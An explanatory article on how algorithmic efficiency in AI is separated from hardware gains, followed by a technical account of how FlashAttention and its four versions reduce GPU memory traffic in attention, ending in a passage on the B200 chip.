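# Algorithmic efficiency in AI since 2022, and whether FlashAttention is part of a steady trend

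## How progress in algorithms is separated from progress in hardware

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) measures how much computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. It has improved a great deal since the early 2010s, which is one reason AI systems keep getting cheaper to build and run. Chips and the programs that drive them have also improved, so falling costs alone do not show which of these improvements was responsible, or whether a particular advance belongs to a trend in algorithms at all. For example, FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, speeds up one core step of language models by using the chip better, while leaving the number of calculations nearly unchanged.

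### Training, operations and chips

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds them to the model, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token a little better. The loss measures how badly the model predicts.

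Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central step is attention. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and combines information from those tokens according to the weights. In "The dogs that chased the cat were tired", attention lets the model draw on "dogs" when it processes "were", even though "cat" is closer.

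A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI development, gives the usual rule of thumb that training a Transformer takes six operations per parameter per token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to determine how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² operations.

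Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of calculations at once. A chip's peak throughput is the most operations per second it can do, according to its specification. Nvidia's V100, a common training chip around 2020, has a peak of 125 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and a version of Nvidia's recent B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion.

Real programs fall well short of peak throughput because data has to move between memory and the arithmetic units, and chips that share a job have to wait for one another. A program's utilisation is the share of peak throughput it achieves. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, but some current runs are lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 21% for steady running in the main text-prediction stage, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

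Outsiders can use these quantities to estimate a model's training compute from a few published details. For example, the developer of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Multiplying that by 86,400 seconds a day, 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

### The cost identity

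The same quantities, turned around, give the price of reaching a fixed level of performance:

cost = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

Better algorithms and better training data lower the number of operations. Faster or cheaper chips raise the peak operations that a dollar buys. Better kernels, the small programs that each carry out one calculation on a GPU, raise utilisation. FlashAttention is a kernel, so almost all of its gain is in utilisation.

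Suppose a training run needs 10²⁴ operations, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations at peak throughput, and the program achieves 40% of that peak. The run costs $2.5 million. Some years later, a better method halves the number of operations needed, new kernels raise utilisation to 60% of peak, and new chips offer 1.5 times as many operations per dollar.

| | Before | After | Gain | Share of the total gain |
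|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 2× | 46% |
| Peak operations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5× | 27% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 1.5× | 27% |
| Cost | $2.5 million | $0.56 million | 4.5× | 100% |

The shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply (2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5), and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the three gains add up to 0.301 + 0.176 + 0.176 = 0.653, and the better algorithm's 0.301 is 46% of that total. Counting dollars saved would be more intuitive, but the shares would then depend on the order of the improvements. The better algorithm would account for 64% of the money saved if it came first, but only 29% if it came last, when the run already costs less.

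*Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later* (2026), a genomics paper, compares the gains from hardware and software in a search for certain strings of DNA letters that never occur in a genome. Ten years of better hardware made the search 2 to 7 times faster, while redesigning the program around the strengths of the chip made it 49 times faster than the best earlier program. Algorithms that are better in the textbook sense brought smaller speedups than theory predicted. On a current laptop, a program from 2009 beats a successor that should, in theory, scale better, so an algorithm's operation count can be a poor guide to its running time.

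The identity is exact, but its terms affect one another. For example, a mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them, perhaps 4 out of 128. This saves operations, but the chips still have to store and update all 128. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that on software the Allen Institute for AI had built for ordinary models, throughput fell as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. They had to rebuild much of the training system to recover the speed. An algorithm that saves many operations can therefore save little money until someone writes the kernels for it.

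Gains from shorter number formats are also hard to classify. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers looks like a hardware gain because a chip does more operations per second on the shorter format, but it also takes algorithmic work, since researchers first have to find ways to train in 8 bits without degrading the model. Neither classification is obviously right, but a comparison only makes sense if it treats these gains the same way on both sides.

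A GPU's activity counter is a poor measure of utilisation because it can stay high while the chip mostly waits for data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore usually count only the operations that the model requires and divide by the chip's peak. But the advertised peak isn't always reliable. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), a system for training on cheaper GPUs, one large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S reached only three quarters of the advertised speed, while a similar test on the 5060Ti reached 108%. Because the advertised figures can be this far off, a difference of a few points in utilisation between two kinds of chip means very little.

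### The AlexNet study

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, set the pattern for measuring operations separately from hardware. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and measured how few operations later networks needed to match it. The target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

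"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" calculates each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of training images (1.28 million) and the number of passes through them needed to reach the target. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of passes fell about 22-fold and the work per pass 2-fold, so training compute fell 44-fold in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

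The progress looked fairly regular. Five networks held the record in turn, at 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and 44 times AlexNet's efficiency. Five steps can show only a rough trend, though, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledged how much the total depended on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Changing the size of the parameter adjustments more smoothly during training often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

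The study also shows that a fall in training cost can reflect more than better algorithms. The number of operations needed to reach a higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network named ResNet-50, fell 10-fold in about four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a public competition for cheap and fast training, cut the cost of reaching that target by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The two figures cover different periods and entrants, so the comparison is only indicative, but better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation could explain the large gap.

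Hernandez and Brown left kernels, utilisation and shorter number formats out of their 44-fold figure on purpose. By their yardstick, FlashAttention would barely register.

Another reason they thought the figure was too low is that it starts when AlexNet already existed, so it leaves out the progress that first made that performance possible. An older method might have needed a hundred or more times the compute to reach it, if it could reach it at all. This seems right, and it affects every measurement of this type, because a fixed target can only show how much the compute needed for a known capability has fallen.

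### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, one kind of model trained at several sizes traces a rising curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because each level of performance takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the size of that shift, expressed as a multiple of compute.

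*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the gain from a new method in terms of compute. Researchers train two models with the same compute C, one using the old method and one using the new. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's higher performance. The gain is C′ ÷ C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

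One can also reverse the comparison and ask how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain this way and writes it as a function of C instead of a single number. Both directions give the same answer if the new curve is parallel to the old one, but if it is steeper, the gain grows with scale and the two answers differ.

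Multiplying the compute-equivalent gain by the actual training compute gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to get the same result. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown calculated that effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in operations, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledged, because it applies a gain from one image-recognition task to language models and game-playing systems.

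Better data also shifts the curve. In a February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho therefore calls the whole shift "software progress", and suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Ho also notes that effective compute can be misleading in the case of distillation, where a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one and reaches a given performance with far less compute of its own. The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation also doesn't let a developer surpass its best existing model, which more effective compute is supposed to do.

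### Why the choice of measure matters

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test used to measure it. The most extreme example in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and ratings. The gain from that extra training was more than 3,900 on following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but on many tests there was no gain. All of these measurements are correct, but their average would not describe the technique's effect on any of the tests.

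The measured rate of progress can also depend on the level of performance chosen. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short 2024 note, Ho cites image-recognition data in which the time for the required compute to halve differs about tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen. Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem but found little sign of it, with efficiency doubling every 16 months at AlexNet's level and every 17 months at ResNet-50's. They did find large differences between tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, so efficiency doubled every six months.

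A claim such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" is incomplete unless it specifies the test, the level of performance and the older method used for comparison.

### Training and running a model

Everything so far concerns the cost of creating a model. Running it for users, called inference, is a separate expense, and a technique can lower one while raising the other. One technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed uses a checker to rate 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the best. It improved results at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. That may be worthwhile for a few hard problems, but it would be far too expensive for a chatbot with a billion users.

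Whether to measure the compute used to train models or to run them depends on the research question. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they wanted to know which systems could be created. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies whether AI could speed up its own development. That question requires measuring the compute used to run models, which determines how much research a fixed stock of chips can do.

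Peak throughput is also a poorer guide to running costs than one might expect. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Epoch AI's Jason Li compared the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) with the raw computing capacity of its chips. Over the year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Current rates for compute and chips

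Two of the quantities behind the cost identity are fairly easy to track, and they provide a scale for judging claims about algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. It estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

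Even hardware progress is uneven over a period this short, although the chip figure makes it look smooth. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount that buyers spent on them, and fitted a trend with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 times a year. Performance for the money grew only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year after buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses specification-sheet speeds, so it excludes utilisation, and it adjusts for number formats, so working with shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

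The cost identity allows a rough check on these rates. If operations grow 5-fold a year, a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, and utilisation stays the same, the cost of a frontier training run should grow about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.5-fold. The periods don't match exactly, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that changes in utilisation have been small compared with the growth in compute. Neither rate includes algorithmic progress, which determines how much performance a given number of operations produces and can't be worked out from chip prices or specifications.

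## How FlashAttention computes attention with less memory traffic

FlashAttention keeps the attention formula the same but changes the order in which a GPU computes it. This is more efficient because far less data moves between the chip's processors and its main memory.

### The table of scores

For each token, the model computes three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant a second token is to the first, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. In the sentence about the dogs, the query of "were" and the key of "dogs" should give a high score. The model turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the values.

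In a text of N tokens, the queries, keys and values form three tables, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. The whole calculation is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ is the table of scores, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the lists are longer. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights by replacing every score s with eˢ, then dividing by the sum of the row's new values. Each layer of a model runs this calculation several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own Q, K and V. d is typically 64 or 128.

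Q, K and V grow in proportion to the length of the text, but the table of scores grows with the square of the length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 8,192 tokens and 2 bytes per score. The table takes 8,192² × 2 bytes, or about 134 MB, for one head, and 4.3 GB for a layer with 32 heads. Q takes only about 2 MB per head when d is 128. For a text four times as long, the scores take about 2 GB per head. Nearly half of the table is empty because tokens draw only on earlier text, but the rest still grows with the square of the length.

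### Why the processors wait

A GPU has several levels of memory, and two matter most here. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for Nvidia's A100. The A100's main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB of fast memory next to it, and together these memories deliver roughly 19 trillion bytes per second. The fast memory is about ten times as fast as the main memory but holds only about 21 MB in total, far less than one head's table of scores needs in the example.

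A standard attention program multiplies Q by Kᵀ and writes the scores to main memory. It reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes the resulting weights to main memory. Then it reads the weights back and multiplies them by V. For N tokens, the scores and the weights are each a table of N² numbers, so a table of that size moves between the processors and main memory four times. For one head with 8,192 tokens, this is 537 MB of traffic, compared with about 8 MB for reading Q, K and V and writing the output.

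Memory traffic slows a program down when the chip does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. A large matrix multiplication can use each number many times, but softmax does only a few operations per score, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory speed. According to *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), processors running standard attention spend more time waiting for data than computing.

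A test by Dao and colleagues shows the imbalance between the time spent moving data and the time spent computing. They ran the attention step of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens at once. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB of data and took 41.7 milliseconds, including the calculations for training. At 1.5 trillion bytes per second, the transfers alone take about 27 milliseconds. The matrix multiplications require roughly 825 billion operations, which even the older V100 GPU would finish in under 7 milliseconds at peak throughput.

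Programmers usually deal with this kind of waiting through kernel fusion, which combines several steps in one kernel so that the data stays in fast memory between them. Attention was hard to fuse for two reasons. Each softmax weight depends on a sum over its whole row, so it can't be final until every score in the row is available. Training also uses the table of weights a second time, so an ordinary fused kernel would still have to write it to main memory.

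### Online softmax

Computers can't apply the softmax formula exactly as written, because eˢ overflows common number formats when a score s reaches about 89. Programs therefore subtract the largest score in the row, m, from every score before taking exponentials. This divides the top and bottom of each fraction by the same amount, so the weights don't change. But the program now has to go through the row three times, first to find the maximum, then to compute the sum, and then to compute the weights.

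Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed how to find the maximum and the sum in a single pass. The program keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ. When a new score x arrives, it updates both:

m_new = max(m, x)

ℓ_new = ℓ × e^(m − m_new) + e^(x − m_new)

The old sum used the old maximum, m, so multiplying that sum by e^(m − m_new) converts it to the new maximum, m_new. This is exact because e^(s − m) × e^(m − m_new) = e^(s − m_new) for every earlier score s. The same rule merges whole blocks of scores in any order, so a GPU can process many blocks at once.

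To compute attention, the program also keeps a running weighted sum of the values, which it rescales by the same factor. Suppose a token has scores 2, 1, 3 and 0, the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and fast memory can hold two scores at a time.

The first block contains the scores 2 and 1. Subtracting the maximum, 2, from each score gives the exponentials e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.368. Their sum is 1.368, and the weighted sum of the values is 1 × 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36. If the text ended here, the output would be 17.36 ÷ 1.368 = 12.69.

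The second block contains the scores 3 and 0, which raise the maximum from 2 to 3. Its exponentials are e⁰ = 1 and e⁻³ = 0.050. The program multiplies both results from the first block by e^(2 − 3) = 0.368 before adding the second block's results to them.

| | First block | First block, rescaled | Second block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1.368 | 0.503 | 1.050 | 1.553 |
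| Weighted sum of values | 17.36 | 6.39 | 31.99 | 38.38 |

The output is 38.38 ÷ 1.553 = 24.71. We can check this by processing all four scores at once. After subtracting their maximum, 3, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135, 1 and 0.050, which add up to 1.553. The weighted sum is 3.68 + 2.71 + 30 + 1.99 = 38.38, so the output is again 24.71. Without the rescaling, the output would have been 20.41.

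### The forward pass

FlashAttention applies this procedure to whole blocks of queries and keys. If the fast memory of one processor can hold M numbers, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The kernel divides K and V into blocks of M/4d rows. It divides Q into blocks of the same height, or of d rows if that is fewer. On an A100, M is about 98,000 for 2-byte numbers, so with d = 128 the rule gives blocks of 192 keys and 128 queries.
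2. It loads one block of K and the matching block of V into fast memory.
3. It loads a block of queries, together with their output so far and the running maximum and sum for each row.
4. It computes the scores for this pair of blocks, and then their row maximums, exponentials and row sums, without leaving fast memory.
5. It rescales the old output, adds the contribution of the new block, and writes the output, maximum and sum back to main memory. It discards the scores.
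6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other blocks of queries, then returns to step 2 for the next block of K and V.

FlashAttention never stores the full table of scores at once. Unlike the worked example, the 2022 version divides by the running sum after every block and undoes that division when the next block arrives, so the stored output is correct for the keys processed so far.

### The backward pass

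The backward pass of training computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the loss. Write P for the table of weights, O for the output, and dO for the gradient of the output, which arrives from the next layer. The gradients for attention are then

dV = PᵀdO

dP = dO Vᵀ

dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ(dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the sum of Pᵢⱼ dPᵢⱼ over the row

dQ = dS K/√d

dK = dSᵀQ/√d

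Here S is the table of scores after the division by √d. Every line depends on P, directly or indirectly, so a standard program keeps that table from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the maximum and sum of each row. In the backward pass it loads blocks of Q and K again, recomputes their scores, and uses the stored maximum and sum to get the final weights directly. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) describes the scheme with a single stored number per row, L = m + ln ℓ, so each weight is e^(s − L). For 8,192 tokens, storing L at 4 bytes a row takes 33 KB per head, compared with 134 MB for the table.

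Dᵢ can be computed without the table, even though it is a sum over a whole row of N entries. Each dPᵢⱼ is the dot product of row i of dO and row j of V, and the rows of V, weighted by Pᵢⱼ, sum to row i of the output O. Dᵢ is therefore the dot product of row i of dO and row i of O, which takes d multiplications.

Recomputing results to save memory was already common in 2022 and normally slowed training. FlashAttention's recomputation speeds up training because a GPU can recompute a block of attention scores faster than it can fetch the block from its main memory.

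### What changes and what doesn't

FlashAttention computes the same mathematical result as standard attention. Rounding can differ slightly because the additions happen in a different order, but this made no visible difference when Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention and with two standard programs. Number formats with very few bits leave less room for error, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines training failures with Flash Attention in these formats.

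FlashAttention performs slightly more operations than standard attention because it recomputes the attention scores. Standard attention takes two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and the recomputation adds a seventh, an increase of about 17%. Dao and colleagues counted a 13% increase, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations. Those totals look too low for the set-up they describe, in which one of these multiplications alone takes 137 billion operations, but the increase is close to the expected 17%.

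FlashAttention reduces the extra memory that attention needs, beyond the inputs and the output, from an amount proportional to N² to one proportional to N, where N is the number of tokens in the text. This makes much longer texts practical on the same chip.

Dao and colleagues proved that standard attention moves Θ(Nd + N²) numbers to or from main memory, while FlashAttention moves Θ(N²d²/M), where Θ means "in proportion to, ignoring constant factors". In FlashAttention, each block of K and V has about M/d rows, so there are about Nd/M blocks. For every block, the kernel goes through all of Q and the output once, which moves about Nd numbers. The total is therefore about Nd/M times Nd, or N²d²/M.

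This is smaller than N² by a factor of M/d². On an A100, ignoring constant factors, that factor is about 24 when d is 64 but only 6 when d is 128, so wider heads benefit much less. In the GPT-2 test, where d was 64, memory traffic fell ninefold, from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and running time fell to 7.3 milliseconds.

FlashAttention's memory use grows linearly with text length, but its memory traffic and arithmetic still grow with the square of the length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. Only the constant factor for traffic is much smaller than in standard attention.

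An experiment by Dao and colleagues supports the claim that memory traffic caused the delay. They varied the block size, since larger blocks mean fewer passes over Q and so less traffic. The forward pass got faster as the blocks grew to about 256 rows. Beyond that size, other factors, such as arithmetic, limited the speed.

### The precursors

Most of the techniques in FlashAttention predate it. Milakov and Gimelshein, at Nvidia, designed online softmax mainly for the last step of a language model, which turns scores for every word in the vocabulary into probabilities. It reduced the number of memory accesses per score from four to three and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast. They noticed that memory was still the bottleneck and suggested fusing softmax with the layer before it, but warned that this would be harder. FlashAttention does this for attention and also fuses the multiplication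 that follows softmax.

Rabe and Staats (2021), at Google, came even closer in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. They computed exact attention block by block with a running maximum, never stored the full table, and recomputed the blocks in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, the extra memory for the forward pass fell from 1 GB to 17 MB. A single TPU, Google's AI chip, could process more than a million tokens. After releasing a draft, they learned that Jang and colleagues had already used part of the method in 2019, postponing the softmax division to the end, though without discussing memory use.

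At 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, Rabe and Staats's method was 8–13% slower than standard attention in the forward pass, and 30–35% slower with gradients included. They attribute this partly to the TPU, on which standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory speed well. Dao and colleagues point instead to a difference in aims, because the earlier method minimised the memory in use at any one time, while FlashAttention minimises memory traffic. Reducing memory use may not make a program faster, because it can occupy very little memory and still move the same data back and forth many times. Reducing traffic also reduces memory use, since a program that moves only A numbers can't fill more than A places in memory.

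FlashAttention was new in 2022 because it aimed to minimise memory traffic and had a kernel that did so in both the forward and backward passes. It keeps one running output, whereas Rabe and Staats kept a separate summary of every block until the end. Its backward pass uses the shortcut for Dᵢ, while theirs relied on a general-purpose recomputation tool. Dao and colleagues wrote the forward pass as a single kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because the usual Python tools did not let them control which data stayed in fast memory. Conceptually, FlashAttention looks like the last of several small steps over four years, but the speed gain came almost entirely with that last step, so a graph of running times would show a jump.

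### How close FlashAttention is to the limit

Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can beat FlashAttention's data traffic of N²d²/M across the whole range of fast-memory sizes M from d to Nd. This result is weak because the proof relies on the top of that range, where fast memory is about as large as the inputs and the bound is just Nd, the traffic needed to write the output. It doesn't rule out a better method at realistic memory sizes.

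Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, closed the gap for M ≥ d² by proving that any method that computes all the scores must move at least on the order of N²d²/M numbers, the same order as FlashAttention. For ordinary matrix multiplication, their proof uses the red-blue pebble game, a model of computation from 1981. In this game, at most M red pebbles mark the values in fast memory, blue pebbles mark those in main memory, and each transfer between the two counts as one move.

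In outline, the proof divides any run of the program into stages of M transfers each. During a stage, the program can use at most 2M numbers from Q and K, because at most M were already in fast memory and it loads at most M more. Each score requires a complete query and a complete key, with d numbers each, so the program has at most 2M/d queries and keys in total. It can compute the most scores when it has M/d of each, which gives (M/d)² scores. Since there are N² scores in total, it needs at least N²d²/M² stages, and at M transfers per stage the traffic is at least N²d²/M.

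The condition M ≥ d² matters because, when fast memory is smaller than that, a program can move less data than FlashAttention by saving half-finished scores and reloading them. Saha and Ye found a method that does this. It writes out the whole table and moves on the order of N²d/√M numbers, which they proved is optimal in this case, at least with ordinary matrix multiplication. On an A100, M is larger than d² when d is below about 310, so heads of the usual size are well within the range where FlashAttention is optimal.

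Saha and Ye proved that for M ≥ d² the same bound applies to any method of multiplying matrices, including faster ones, provided that the program computes QKᵀ explicitly at some point. The bound holds even if the program never writes QKᵀ to main memory.

*On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proved the corresponding bound for gradients, so FlashAttention is optimal in both the forward and backward passes when M is at least d², and in neither when M is smaller. Some specialised training methods also need second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change. Givans and colleagues showed that computing these takes memory traffic of the same order and built a kernel that achieves it. On one A100, the kernel handled a single attention layer with 262,144 tokens, while the standard software ran out of memory at 8,192.

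The original pebble game requires all the inputs of an operation to be in fast memory at the same time, but real programs often add up a long sum piece by piece. Dropping this rule considerably lowers the minimum traffic for some calculations. Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman (2025) showed in *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* that the bound for attention stays the same.

The remaining condition is that the program computes every score, which approximate methods can avoid. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias, 2026) analyses a method that replaces the exponential in softmax with a polynomial. Without the exponential, the program can combine the keys with the values first and never needs a table of N² scores. Memory traffic then grows almost linearly with N.

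This is a large improvement in theory, but at ordinary sizes it would probably make things worse. The method replaces the table of scores with tables that have N rows and one column for each possible term of the polynomial. For d = 64 and a polynomial of degree 4, that is about 814,000 columns, so the tables would take more memory than the scores unless the text were longer than about 814,000 tokens.

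Rearranging the calculation therefore cannot reduce the traffic of exact attention much further. The bounds ignore constant factors, so a better kernel might still cut traffic by a factor of two or so. But in the GPT-2 test, FlashAttention's 4.4 GB of traffic would take only about 3 of its 7.3 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time went on arithmetic and on imperfect use of the arithmetic units. Traffic can also fall if chips have more fast memory, if numbers use fewer bits, or if several heads share the same keys and values, but these gains require a new chip or a change to the model. Further progress on the kernel depends on details of the hardware, and Dao and colleagues warned that a kernel written for one generation of GPUs may not carry over to the next.

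## Measured speed of the four FlashAttention versions, 2022 to 2026

All four versions of FlashAttention use the same block-by-block method. Versions 1 and 2 target Nvidia's A100 chip, version 3 the H100 and version 4 the B200. The kernel's top speed rose about tenfold from version 1 to version 4, while the chips' peak throughput rose about sevenfold, so most of the growth came from hardware.

The table shows each version's best forward-pass speed with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The figures come mainly from the papers that introduced the versions: Dao and colleagues; Dao (2023, *FlashAttention-2*); Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024, *FlashAttention-3*); and Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026, *FlashAttention-4*).

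| Version | Date | Chip | Top speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Speedup of attention | Speedup of whole-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2022 | A100 | about 156 | 50% | up to 7.6× standard attention | 1.15× to 3.5×, depending on model and baseline |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 73% | 1.7–3.0× version 1 | up to 1.3× version 1 |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740, later 840 | 75%, later 85% | 1.5–2.0× version 2 | none given |
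| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | up to 1.3× cuDNN 9.13 and 2.7× Triton | none given |

cuDNN is Nvidia's own library of kernels, and Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels more easily. The speed of version 1 is a calculation, because Dao and colleagues reported running times instead of operations per second. Dao later put its forward pass at 30–50% of the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s, and its backward pass at 25–35%. All the top speeds are best cases. Version 2, for example, reaches anywhere from 50% to 73% of peak, depending on the settings.

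### Versions 1 to 3

Version 1 removed most of the memory traffic but still used at most half of the A100's peak throughput. Large matrix multiplications can reach 80–90% of peak, so Dao looked for the remaining delays.

Version 1 was slow partly because of the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. The A100's tensor cores, which multiply matrices, reach 312 TFLOP/s. The chip does other arithmetic at only 19.5 TFLOP/s, so one operation in softmax takes as long as 16 operations in a matrix multiplication. Version 2 reduces this other arithmetic by dividing the output by the running sum once, at the end, instead of after every block as version 1 does.

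Idle processors also slowed version 1. Version 1 gives each attention head of each text to one of the A100's 108 processors. This works well for a large batch of short texts, but long texts usually come in small batches, and a single text with 16 heads would leave 92 processors idle. Version 2 also divides each head's queries among processors, an idea Phil Tillet first implemented in Triton.

Version 2 also changes how the threads within a processor share the work. In version 1, each group of threads handles some of the keys and values, so the groups must write partial results to fast memory and add them up. In version 2, each group handles some of the queries and computes its own rows of the output, so the groups don't need to combine results. Together, the changes made attention about twice as fast on the same chip.

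On the H100, version 2 reached only about 35% of peak speed. The H100 can copy data and multiply matrices while its other units keep working, but version 2 mostly finishes one step before starting the next. In version 3, some threads only load data while others only compute.

Version 3 also overlaps softmax with the matrix multiplications. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With heads of size 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. Shah and colleagues had two groups of threads take turns, one computing exponentials while the other uses the tensor cores. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. Each group also starts multiplying the next block before it has finished softmax on the current one. In a separate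 test, the complete kernel reached 661 TFLOP/s, compared with 582 without the overlap inside each group and 570 without separate threads for loading and computing.

The July 2024 preprint reported a top speed of 740 TFLOP/s, and the later conference paper by Shah and colleagues reported 840. The figures are for slightly different 16-bit formats, but they suggest that further tuning can increase speed by more than 10% on the same chip.

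Version 3 can also run the forward pass with 8-bit numbers, at up to 1,300 TFLOP/s. A few unusually large entries can make 8-bit calculations much less accurate, so the kernel multiplies Q and K by the same random rotation. This spreads the large values across many entries, and the rotation cancels when the kernel computes QKᵀ. In a test with artificial outliers, the error was 2.6 times lower than in a simpler 8-bit program, but this improvement disappeared when the rotation was removed.

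### Why the B200 needed a new design

The B200 multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers at 2,250 TFLOP/s, more than twice as fast as the H100. But in each clock cycle, each of its processors computes only 16 exponentials and reads only 128 bytes from its fast memory, the same as on the H100.

Zadouri and colleagues calculated how many cycles each step takes for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with heads of size 128. The two matrix multiplications require 4 × 128³ operations. Each processor on a B200 does 8,192 of these per cycle, so the multiplications take 1,024 cycles. The block also needs 128² exponentials, which take another 1,024 cycles at 16 per cycle. On the H100, whose processors do 4,096 matrix operations per cycle, the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials.

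A kernel that did these two steps one after the other would therefore use the B200's tensor cores only half the time. Version 3 can't serve as a starting point because it relies on H100 instructions that the B200 doesn't support.

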